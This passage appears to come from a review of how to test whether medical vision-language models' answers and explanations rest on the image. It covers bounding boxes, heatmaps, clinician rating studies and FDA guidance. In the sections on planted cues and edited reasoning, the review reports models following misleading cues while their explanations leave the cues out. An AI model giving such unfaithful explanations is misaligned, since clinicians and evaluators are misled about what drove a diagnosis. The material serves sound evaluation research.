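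GPT-5.1's 75% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing the side. Radiology images conventionally show the patient's left on the viewer's right, so the model may have taken "left kidney" to mean the left of the picture. If so, it made one consistent mistake that a developer could correct.

#### What training does to the boxes

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 medical questions and answers, which raised its score on open-ended SLAKE questions from 37.2% to 80.0%. But the trained model gave no usable box in 418 attempts, a failure that its answers alone would not have revealed. When asked for a box, it replied with phrases such as "Left Lung".

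Adding box requests to the training made the model produce boxes again. With shuffled boxes, which taught the format but not the location, the model produced a box every time, with a mean IoU of 0.02. With correct boxes in about 15% of the training examples, the IoU was 0.39. About half of the test images had also been in the training set. On the other half, which gives a fairer measure, the IoU was 0.36, still higher than that of any untrained model in the study.

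An accurate box does not show that the model based its answer on that region, though. The model drew its boxes in response to separate requests, and most of them outlined organs, so a high IoU mainly shows that it can locate organs. Learning to draw correct boxes also seems to have had little effect on the answers, since accuracy on SLAKE's yes/no and one-word questions was about the same after training with correct boxes (78.4%) as with shuffled ones (79.7%).

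A wrong answer on an image cropped to the correct box is poor evidence that the model's original answer did not use that region. Chen and colleagues cropped images this way for 589 questions, and accuracy on the yes/no and one-word questions fell for all four models they tried, by 0.9 to 18.0 points. They attribute the drop to the loss of the surrounding anatomy. Some of the questions asked about position or size, which are hard to judge from a crop, and nobody tried a crop of the same size elsewhere in the image. When Wu and colleagues kept the whole image and supplied the region's coordinates, accuracy rose, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation.

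### Training data that ties words to regions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, attribute poor pointing to a lack of suitable data. Radiology reports rarely give locations, and images with outlined regions come with hardly any text. They took outlines drawn by experts in eight public collections, turned each into a box, and had a VLM write a description meant to fit only that region. Rules then checked words about size and position against the outline, and a second model checked whether the image supported the text. This produced 35,480 sets of image, description and box. Medical annotators accepted 78% of a test sample, and most of the rejected descriptions fitted several similar objects, such as neighbouring cells.

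Training on this data raised MedGemma-4B's localisation score from 3.5 to 33.1 on lung CT and from 17.1 to 72.8 on fetal ultrasound. The score stayed near zero on images of bacteria.

The group also gave the model descriptions of two different targets in the same image and counted a success only if it located both. A model that draws its box around the most striking object, whatever the description, scores zero. MedGemma-4B rose from 2.3% to 55.9% on the ultrasound images, compared with 21.3% after training on plain category names. On lung CT, it rose from 1.4% to 13.1%.

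The ultrasound result may make the model look better than it is. Those images show the same two structures each time, the fetal head and the mother's pubic joint, so the model could have learned where each one usually lies. Lung lesions can appear in many places, and no model in the comparison scored above 25% on them. Like an answer, a box can follow learned expectations, in this case about location, rather than the image.

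#### Does the diagnosis use the box?

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to locate the relevant image regions as part of their reasoning. Three doctors marked these regions on about 12,000 brain MRI slices, described them, graded the shrinkage, and assigned one of three stages of dementia. A model trained on this data first writes the coordinates of boxes around the regions, then the description, the grade and the diagnosis. For the model ExGra-Med, the mean overlap between its boxes and the doctors' (IoU, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.25, compared with 0.04 after training on explanations generated by GPT-4.1.

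Varying the training data shows how much the boxes contributed to the diagnosis.

| What ExGra-Med learned to write | Accuracy of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| Description, grade and diagnosis, without boxes | 44.4% |
| The same, with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| The same, with the correct boxes | 60.4% |

Le-Duc and colleagues take this as proof that accurate boxes matter. They do seem to matter, but boxes from other images gave 11 of the 16 points that correct boxes gave. One reason may be that the relevant regions lie in much the same place in every brain, so a borrowed box is often roughly right. The numbers are also less reliable than 1,542 test slices suggest, because the slices come from only nine patients.

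The team also supplied the correct boxes at test time, as coordinates, and accuracy rose by only about 2 points, far less than it should have if the diagnosis had depended heavily on the coordinates. Highlighting the regions on the image itself worked better, with 73% accuracy against 62%. Supplying the doctors' descriptions with the boxes gave 99%, but a description such as "No atrophy, no widening of the temporal horn" nearly gives the diagnosis. The model's diagnosis evidently followed the descriptions far more closely than the boxes.

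### What a heatmap measures

Even if a model cannot point reliably, its internal values may still show what it used. A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that a given method identifies as influencing the output, and different methods measure different things.

An attention map shows how much weight the model gives each image token when it produces the answer. *PSF-Med* describes a typical procedure for MedGemma. The researchers average the weights over the middle layers, stretch the 16 by 16 grid of image tokens to the size of the image, and keep the tenth of the image with the highest weights. The resulting map shows where the model takes information from, but not whether that information changed the answer.

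Gradient methods measure how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* traces them from simple image classifiers to later methods such as Grad-CAM, which combine the gradient with the activity of a layer inside the network. Their weakness is that the effect of a slight change can differ from the effect of removing the evidence. If a large effusion makes a model almost certain of "Yes", small changes to the pixels have little effect, so the gradient can be close to zero over the effusion even though it determined the answer.

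Removing parts of the image is more direct. The evaluator hides one patch at a time and records

importance of a patch = lead of the answer with the whole image − lead with the patch hidden

where the lead is how far the model's score for its answer exceeds that of the alternative. If hiding a patch reduces the lead from 2.0 to 1.4, the patch gets 0.6. With a 16 by 16 grid this takes 256 extra runs per image. It can also miss evidence that spans many patches, because hiding one patch of a large effusion leaves the rest in view.

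#### Randomising the model

A heatmap that looks the same whatever the model has learned cannot explain the model's answer. Researchers test for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking that the map degrades. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* calls this the minimum requirement for a heatmap method. A related test retrains the model with half of its labels changed, after which its maps should differ from those of the well-trained model. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied this second test to photographs of the retina.

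Some popular methods do poorly, producing maps that still resemble the originals after the network's weights are randomised. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-trace classifiers, most maps lost all resemblance, but those from three gradient methods kept some. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports a more striking case with LeGrad, a method for transformers, the type of network behind most VLMs. Randomising the network's last block changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of the images but barely changed the heatmaps, which still correlated with the originals at above 0.93.

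These models were all classifiers. Passing the check also proves little. The cattle study notes that its gradient-based maps passed, although no specialist had assessed whether they fell on a lesion.

### Heatmaps of medical VLMs against outlines and against the answer

The most common way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with an expert's outline. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between a classifier's Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of tumours. *MATEX* (Imran, Lee and Lee, 2026) claims that its maps for medical vision-language models are more faithful, citing closer agreement with expert annotations. Agreement with an expert makes a map plausible, but *MedXplain-VQA* (2025) points out that a plausible map can still fail to reflect how the model decided.

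In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested both properties on chest X-rays. They compared several kinds of heatmap from MedGemma-4B and other VLMs with radiologists' boxes and outlines, and then with the effects of removing image patches one at a time. They used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls to show that a good heatmap could pass these tests.

On 637 films where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, MedGemma's attention covered an average of 3.7% of the box. It covered 4.2% of a box shifted to one side and 5.2% of a random box far away, so its attention was not concentrated on the finding. On 643 films with outlines, no VLM heatmap placed more than 22% of its weight inside the outline. The paper treats this as a failure that the classifiers avoid.

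The 22% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Even an uninformative map would place some weight inside the outline, in proportion to the outline's area. The best VLM map had 21.4% of its weight inside, compared with about 15% for a shuffled map, and one of the classifiers that passed had only 20.9%. When the image was revealed in the order given by the heatmap, the classifier's map beat a random order by 0.024, and the VLMs' differences were as large as that at most. On these measures, the VLMs and the controls are closer than the paper's summary suggests.

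The comparison with patch removal is more damaging. If attention marked the regions that mattered, the two maps should correlate positively. On the first set of films, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for the MedGemma versions and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. On a second set, MedGemma's was about +0.06. These correlations are so weak, whatever their sign, that the hot spots are almost no guide to which patches affected the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan give no such correlation for the classifiers, however, so it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score.

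LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence on its answers. Its heatmap still had a slight positive correlation with that influence (0.14), which alone could have made the model seem the best explained of the group. This is a good reason to run the missing-image test before looking at heatmaps.

An answer may rest on the image even if its heatmap is poor. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, does not expose its attention, so researchers hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On one set of films, hiding the boxed region had a clearly larger effect on the answer's lead, by 0.57. On the other, the difference was 0.04 and could be zero.

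### Does the explanation admit a planted cue?

Evaluators can also use the wrong hints from the previous tests to check an explanation. They plant a cue that points to a wrong answer, and if the model's answer follows it, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moll and colleagues tried this in 2025 on chest X-ray questions. They added a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did, and accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation.

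A model that acknowledges a cue is easily mistaken for one that resists it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two behaviours using general-purpose models and simple pictures of coloured shapes. They drew marks on the image that indicated a wrong colour, then added a sentence supporting the same colour. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures that it had read correctly without cues.

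| Cues | Answer follows the cue | Answer follows, and the explanation mentions no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 (88%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Marks and a sentence | 49 of 50 (98%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The model gave more wrong answers than before, but its explanations mentioned one of the causes more often. The share of errors that were silent therefore fell from 80% to 12%, which would look like a huge improvement if only silent errors were counted. Of the 49 errors the model made with both cues, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the sentence, and eight with one that mentioned the marks on the image.

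Asking the model to list its evidence and name any cues did not solve the problem. On 40 of the pictures, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cue 39 times. The pictures showed polygons, not scans, and other models showed different patterns. The failure to mention image cues is the most worrying result for scans, because an arrow or ruler on a film is that type of cue.

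### Editing the model's own reasoning

If a model writes its reasoning before the answer, the evaluator can change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. Bhowal and colleagues did this with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on VQA-RAD. A language model edited one clinical detail in what the model had written, for example from an enlarged heart to a normal one, and worked out which answer the new text implied. The score is

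answers that move to the implied value / edits that should change the answer

They presented each edit both by quoting the edited text in the prompt as evidence and by inserting it as though the model had just written it, so that the model only had to add the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Inserted as the model's own text | 73.5% | 61.6% |
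| Inserted, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of the answers, so the answers changed mainly because the edits changed the meaning. For LLaVA-Med, the effect depended heavily on how the edited text was delivered. When the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier finding, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16.0% of the time. An evaluator who has only prompt access to a model may therefore badly underestimate how much its reasoning affects its answers.

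When the prompt quoted the text as evidence, edits that changed the side, such as left to right, had the least effect in both models. The rate was 3.4% of only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 26.3% of only 38 for MedGemma. With inserted text, side edits still had the least effect in LLaVA-Med, but not in MedGemma. A clinician who reads "left" in the reasoning cannot assume that the answer refers to the left.

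Bhowal and colleagues argue that a high score means the reasoning an auditor reads is what produced the answer, but that reasoning may not be based on the image. Suppose a model ignores the film, writes "there is fluid at the left base" because the question mentions an effusion, and then answers "Yes". If changing the sentence to "there is no fluid" changes the answer to "No", the model gets a perfect score without using the film. MedGemma followed the quoted edits more often when a grey rectangle replaced the image (68.3%) than when it had the image (55.9%).

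LLaVA-Med's reasoning was also short, at about 11 words per question. Much of it, such as a remark that the heart appears enlarged, nearly gives the answer, so the model can follow an edit to such a sentence by doing little more than copying it.

### Which check answers which question

An evaluator can test whether an answer depended on the finding it cites by combining two of these ideas. The evaluator takes the finding from the explanation, erases it from the image as Gurram and colleagues did, and makes a matched control edit elsewhere. The other checks are for narrower questions.

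| Question | Check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cited finding in the image? | A specialist compares the text with the image | Whether the answer depended on it |
| Does the answer respond to the image? | Visual reliance score and image sensitivity, with an opposite-label swap | Which part of the image mattered |
| Can the model find what it names? | IoU with an expert's box | Whether the answer used that region |
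| Does the box follow the words? | Descriptions of two targets in one image | Whether the answer follows the box |
| Does the heatmap reflect what the model learned? | Randomised weights | Whether the hot regions affected the answer |
| Do the hot regions affect the answer? | Comparison with patch removal | Whether they contain the medical evidence |
| Does the explanation admit a known influence? | A planted cue, in the text or on the image | Whether the model resists it, and what else it leaves out |
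| Does the answer follow the written reasoning? | One edited detail, inserted as the model's own text | Whether the reasoning came from the image |
| Does the answer depend on the cited finding? | Erasure of that finding, with a matched control edit | Whether the erasure was clean |

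## How clinicians judge grounding, and how well

Judging whether a cited finding is in the image requires someone who can read the image. In a typical rating study, a clinician sees the scan, the question and the model's written rationale, then scores the rationale. The score may cover the described findings, the logic that leads from them to the answer, or the "legitimacy" of the whole reply, which roughly means how credible it is as radiology.

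Researchers sometimes cite high scores from clinicians as evidence that a model's answers rest on the image, but the clinicians see only the text and the scan.

### Right answers with wrong descriptions

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. It tested GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, the quiz that Buckley and colleagues also used. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, in separate sections. Nine physicians from different specialties marked every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

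GPT-4V answered 169 of the questions correctly (81.6%), slightly more than the physicians did without looking anything up (77.8%). The physicians found a flaw in at least one section for 60 of those correct answers (35.5%). The image description was flawed in 46 cases, the reasoning in 21 and the medical knowledge in 15. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not identify two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, as coming from the same disease.

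A wrong description followed by a right answer suggests that the answer came from something other than the image, such as the patient history, though a model might also recognise a rash that it describes badly. The marking scheme also penalised missing details, so some of the 46 flaws may be omissions rather than inventions. The other 109 correct answers had rationales with no flaw, but this shows only that the text fitted the image.

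Extra physicians marked 34 of the cases a second time, which shows how far two doctors agree. The usual measure is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters can agree on 90% of descriptions and still do not much better than chance. If each approves 90 of 100 descriptions, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

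In the study by Jin and colleagues, the doctors agreed least about the image description, the section that matters most for grounding. Kappa was 0.47 for the image description, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning.

Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. There were only nine physicians, and each had different questions, so specialty could explain part of this. Still, we would expect this correlation if finding a false description takes the same skill as reading the image. All nine had the official answer and explanation while marking the rationales, which a clinician using a model on a new patient would not have.

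### High marks for models that gained little from the images

Two studies by overlapping groups of radiologists used the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists rate 368 replies from four models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one. A single rating covered the whole reply, including the image interpretation and the explanation. The rated replies answered the 92 questions of the 2024 examination, but the accuracy figures below cover 233 questions from three years.

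| Model | Median rating from each radiologist | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 and 5 | 70% | 59% |
| o3 | 4 and 4.5 | 72% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 and 3 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 and 2 | 42% | 44% |

o3's ratings were almost as high as Gemini's, although the images raised o3's accuracy by only 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the ratings would have thought that both models made good use of the scans.

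The two radiologists agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.855 (which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). Part of that may be agreement about which answers were right. In the paper's worked example, a man with a brain tumour, both radiologists gave a 5 to the two replies with the correct diagnosis and a 1 to the two with the wrong one.

In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) used two ratings. The Findings rating covered only the description of the images, while the Overall rating also covered the reasoning and the answer. Kappa was 0.65 for Findings and 0.77 for Overall, so here too the raters agreed less about the image descriptions than about the responses as a whole.

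The team also ran each of the 94 rated questions without images and with images taken at random from another question in the same examination. The table shows how many answers were correct and, in the last column, how many replies had an average Findings rating of 2.5 or lower.

| Model | Right images | No images | Another question's images | Low Findings rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 | 13 |
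| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 | 27 |

The ratings seem to reflect something about image use, since Gemini 3 Pro, which gained the most from the images, also had the fewest poor descriptions. But 67 of Claude Opus 4.5's 94 replies avoided a low Findings rating even though the model gained nothing from the images on these questions. It may have described the scans well enough and then answered from the text, but the Findings rating can't show whether it did.

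Miki and colleagues regard the shuffled images as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro improved because it interpreted the scans. That seems right for Gemini, which answered 18 fewer questions correctly when the images were wrong. The other two models hardly improved. Gemini still answered 65 of the 94 questions correctly with images that belonged to a different question, which suggests that the text of a board examination often gives away the answer.

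The two raters then sorted the 109 poorly rated descriptions by type of error. This total includes descriptions from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 47, the model described a lesion that was not there; in 37, it described a real lesion badly; and in 22, it missed the main finding. The raters put only 3 in the category "image ignored", all from GPT-5.1.

That last number is easy to misread because it counts only replies that showed no attempt to interpret the images. If a model writes a fluent description of a scan without using the scan, the reply is not counted.

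One question showed a lung scan with air flow and blood flow reduced in a similar pattern. All four models described the air flow as normal and diagnosed a mismatch between the two, the textbook sign of a clot in the lung. The models appear to have given the expected finding instead of the visible one, although four of the five newly qualified radiologists who took the examination also got the question wrong. A rater who would have made the same mistake cannot be relied on to catch it in a model's rationale.

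Miki and colleagues point out that a model can infer a plausible description from the question, that some of these descriptions will be right by chance, and that radiologists may then rate them highly. A high rating in their study therefore does not confirm that the model interpreted the image.

### When 88% of the explanations pass

*Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on ECG-R1, a model that receives a picture of a heart trace together with clinical text. An upside-down T wave on the trace can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood, but it often has a harmless cause. The model has to tell the two apart, writing its reasoning first and then answering "yes" or "no".

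Two cardiologists checked the reasoning for 100 randomly chosen cases without knowing the true diagnosis or the model's prediction. They judged whether it agreed with the trace, was logically coherent and was medically accurate. In 88% of the cases they found a sound clinical basis for the diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model's decisions were grounded in valid clinical evidence.

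The model's accuracy at the hospital that supplied its training data was only about 75%. If the 100 cases were typical of that hospital, about 25 of the answers were wrong, but the cardiologists rejected only 12 of the rationales. At least 13 of the rationales they accepted would then have led to a wrong diagnosis. This can happen because the true diagnosis came from an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and a trace can suggest poor blood supply in someone whose arteries are clear. Two cardiologists can therefore accept a rationale without the answer being right or grounded.

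Cheng and colleagues also wanted to rule out that ECG-R1 relied on shortcuts in the text, which could include a cardiologist's impression of the trace. They compared it with models that received only the picture, which scored 60–62%. This is the wrong control, because if ECG-R1 does better than models that have no text, the text may well be the reason. A text-only model trained on the same data would have addressed the worry, but the comparison does not include one.

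They acknowledge that training rewarded only the format and the final answer, so the model could learn to write plausible but medically flawed reasoning. They do not report how often the two cardiologists agreed.

### What the rater cannot see

A model can raise its rationale score, like its accuracy, by repeating a common finding regardless of the image. If 60 of 100 chest films show an effusion on the left, a model that ignores the films and always writes "the left costophrenic angle is blunted" gets 60 sentences marked correct. A model that reads the films and describes 75 of them correctly scores only 15 points higher.

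Clinicians can compare a model's explanations with and without the image to see whether the image changed them. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, Agbareia, Omar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to explain its diagnosis in 40 cases, first from the patient's history alone and then with the image added. Two physicians reviewed the explanations. GPT-4o cited visual evidence in 33 cases, but adding the image substantially changed its explanation in only 18 and its diagnosis in 8. In at least 15 cases, it cited the image although its explanation stayed much the same.

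Some of those 15 may be legitimate, since an image can confirm what the history suggested. But a rater who had only the second explanation could not tell whether the image had confirmed the answer or image details had merely been added to it.

The rater's own reading is also an inconsistent standard. The two radiologists in the masking test changed their answers at very different rates when a rectangle hid the same findings. Specialists also still saw some lesions that software was supposed to have erased.

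### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

An explanation might help a doctor notice that an answer is wrong even if raters cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis.

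One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a differential diagnosis (five candidates in order of likelihood, each with a short justification), or a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
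| Differential diagnosis | 209 words | 65% for the first candidate | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain of thought clearly improved the radiologists' accuracy. They were 7.2 points more accurate with it than with a diagnosis alone, although the interval for that difference extends down to 0.3 points.

The chain-of-thought group also got better advice, as the third column shows, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the format. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit from the chain of thought in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice and its explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the chain of thought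 no longer had a significant benefit. That restriction also removed many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference, so it remains unclear whether the format itself helps.

#### Following wrong advice

The next table gives the share of assessments in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the differential diagnosis, the comparison uses the first candidate on the list.

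| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. In the latter comparison, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as without it (25.0–30.6%).

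The second column is more worrying if doctors are expected to check explanations against the scan. When the chain of thought contained errors but reached the right diagnosis, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct. They may have recognised the diagnosis for themselves and not minded the errors.

These rates come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases with the chain of thought, five with the diagnosis alone and seven with the differential, and some of those cases may have been harder than others. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 also may not have followed it, since they could have reached that diagnosis independently.

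The experiment is less informative about short answers than its labels suggest. The "diagnosis alone" averaged 63 words, and the published example mentions the mass in the eye and the lesions in the liver that support the diagnosis, so it is hardly a directive output. The case descriptions could also describe the imaging findings. In the same example, the text includes the MRI finding of a mass in the right orbit, so a radiologist could check much of the model's reasoning without opening the image.

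The improvement in accuracy does not show that the explanations were faithful. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so radiologists who copied its answers would have improved too. An explanation can also help by reminding a doctor of a disease or sign, even if the model's answer did not depend on it. Spitzer and colleagues themselves cite evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, which makes them less useful for checking its reasoning.

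### What US guidance expects a clinician to review

The result for differential diagnosis is awkward for regulators, because FDA treats a list of options as supporting a clinician's judgement. Its guidance on clinical decision support, last revised on January 29, 2026, sets four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as reports and test results, must support rather than direct the clinician, and must allow the clinician to review its recommendations independently.

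FDA's examples show how the criteria on images and directives combine.

| What the software does | Analyses an image? | Gives a directive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes a stroke caused by a blockage from one caused by bleeding, using a scan | Yes | Yes | Device |
| Lists possible diagnoses in order, based on how an abnormality looks in an image | Yes | No | Device |
| Drafts a report summary with one specific diagnosis, based on the radiologist's own findings | No | Yes | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is appropriate |

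The leniency in the last row is new. The 2022 guidance clearly counted a single selected output as a directive, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The 2026 version keeps that rule but relaxes enforcement where only one option makes clinical sense.

A VLM that reads scans does not benefit from this. In slides for an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) say FDA will continue to oversee software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, because it analyses images and because it directs the clinician's judgement. Rewording "pneumothorax present" as a list of possibilities would address only the second reason.

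To support independent review, FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. This information is useful, but a developer could provide all of it for a model that answers from the referral note and ignores the scan.

In one example in the guidance, FDA comes closer to asking for a faithful explanation. The example describes software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. FDA says the software fails the independent-review criterion partly because the clinician cannot learn which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. A plausible rationale would meet that need only if it named the variables that actually influenced them.

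FDA may address such models more directly. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), says the proposed framework has two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. "Biopsy this lesion" would presumably rank much higher on the second axis than a sentence in a draft report.

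### A rating procedure

Clinicians' ratings are still worth collecting, because no program can yet be trusted to determine whether a subtle finding is on a film. The following procedure, which none of these rating studies used in full, is meant to avoid the problems described above.

1. Raters read the image first. They write down what they see, with the side and the location, before they get the model's text or the official answer. Otherwise the text tells them what to look for.
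2. They mark each claim separately. "Small effusion on the left with a blunted angle" contains four claims, about the presence, size and side of the fluid and about the angle. Each gets "visible", "not visible" or "cannot tell". Medical knowledge, logic and the final answer get marks of their own, so that a correct diagnosis does not lift the score for the description.
3. The evaluator mixes in rationales that the model wrote without the right image. A scan of the same type from another patient works better than a blank one, because a remark that the image is missing would give the trick away. The rater always compares the text with the original scan.
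4. Raters do not know which model wrote a rationale or which image it had, and the order is random.
5. At least two raters mark every rationale independently. The evaluator reports their agreement on the image claims separately from their agreement on everything else, as it was before any discussion.

The third step gives the ratings a baseline. The useful number is a difference:

image margin = share of image claims visible, right image − share of image claims visible, other patient's image

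Suppose raters can see 82% of a model's claims in the patient's scan when the model was given that scan, and 58% when it was given another patient's. The model can reach 58% by making claims that are usually true, and the right scan adds 24 points. With 100 claims in each group, each from a different patient, the 95% interval for that difference would be about 12 to 36 points, so a few dozen cases are not enough to compare two models.

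A positive margin shows that the description depends on the scan. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that the answer may still not depend on it, so the answer also needs a swap or an erasure test.

The procedure also requires a rationale to rate, and a bare "Yes" has none. If the evaluator asks for a rationale after the model has answered, that rationale played no part in producing the answer. If the evaluator asks for it before the answer, the model is no longer giving the short answer that the clinician would have received.
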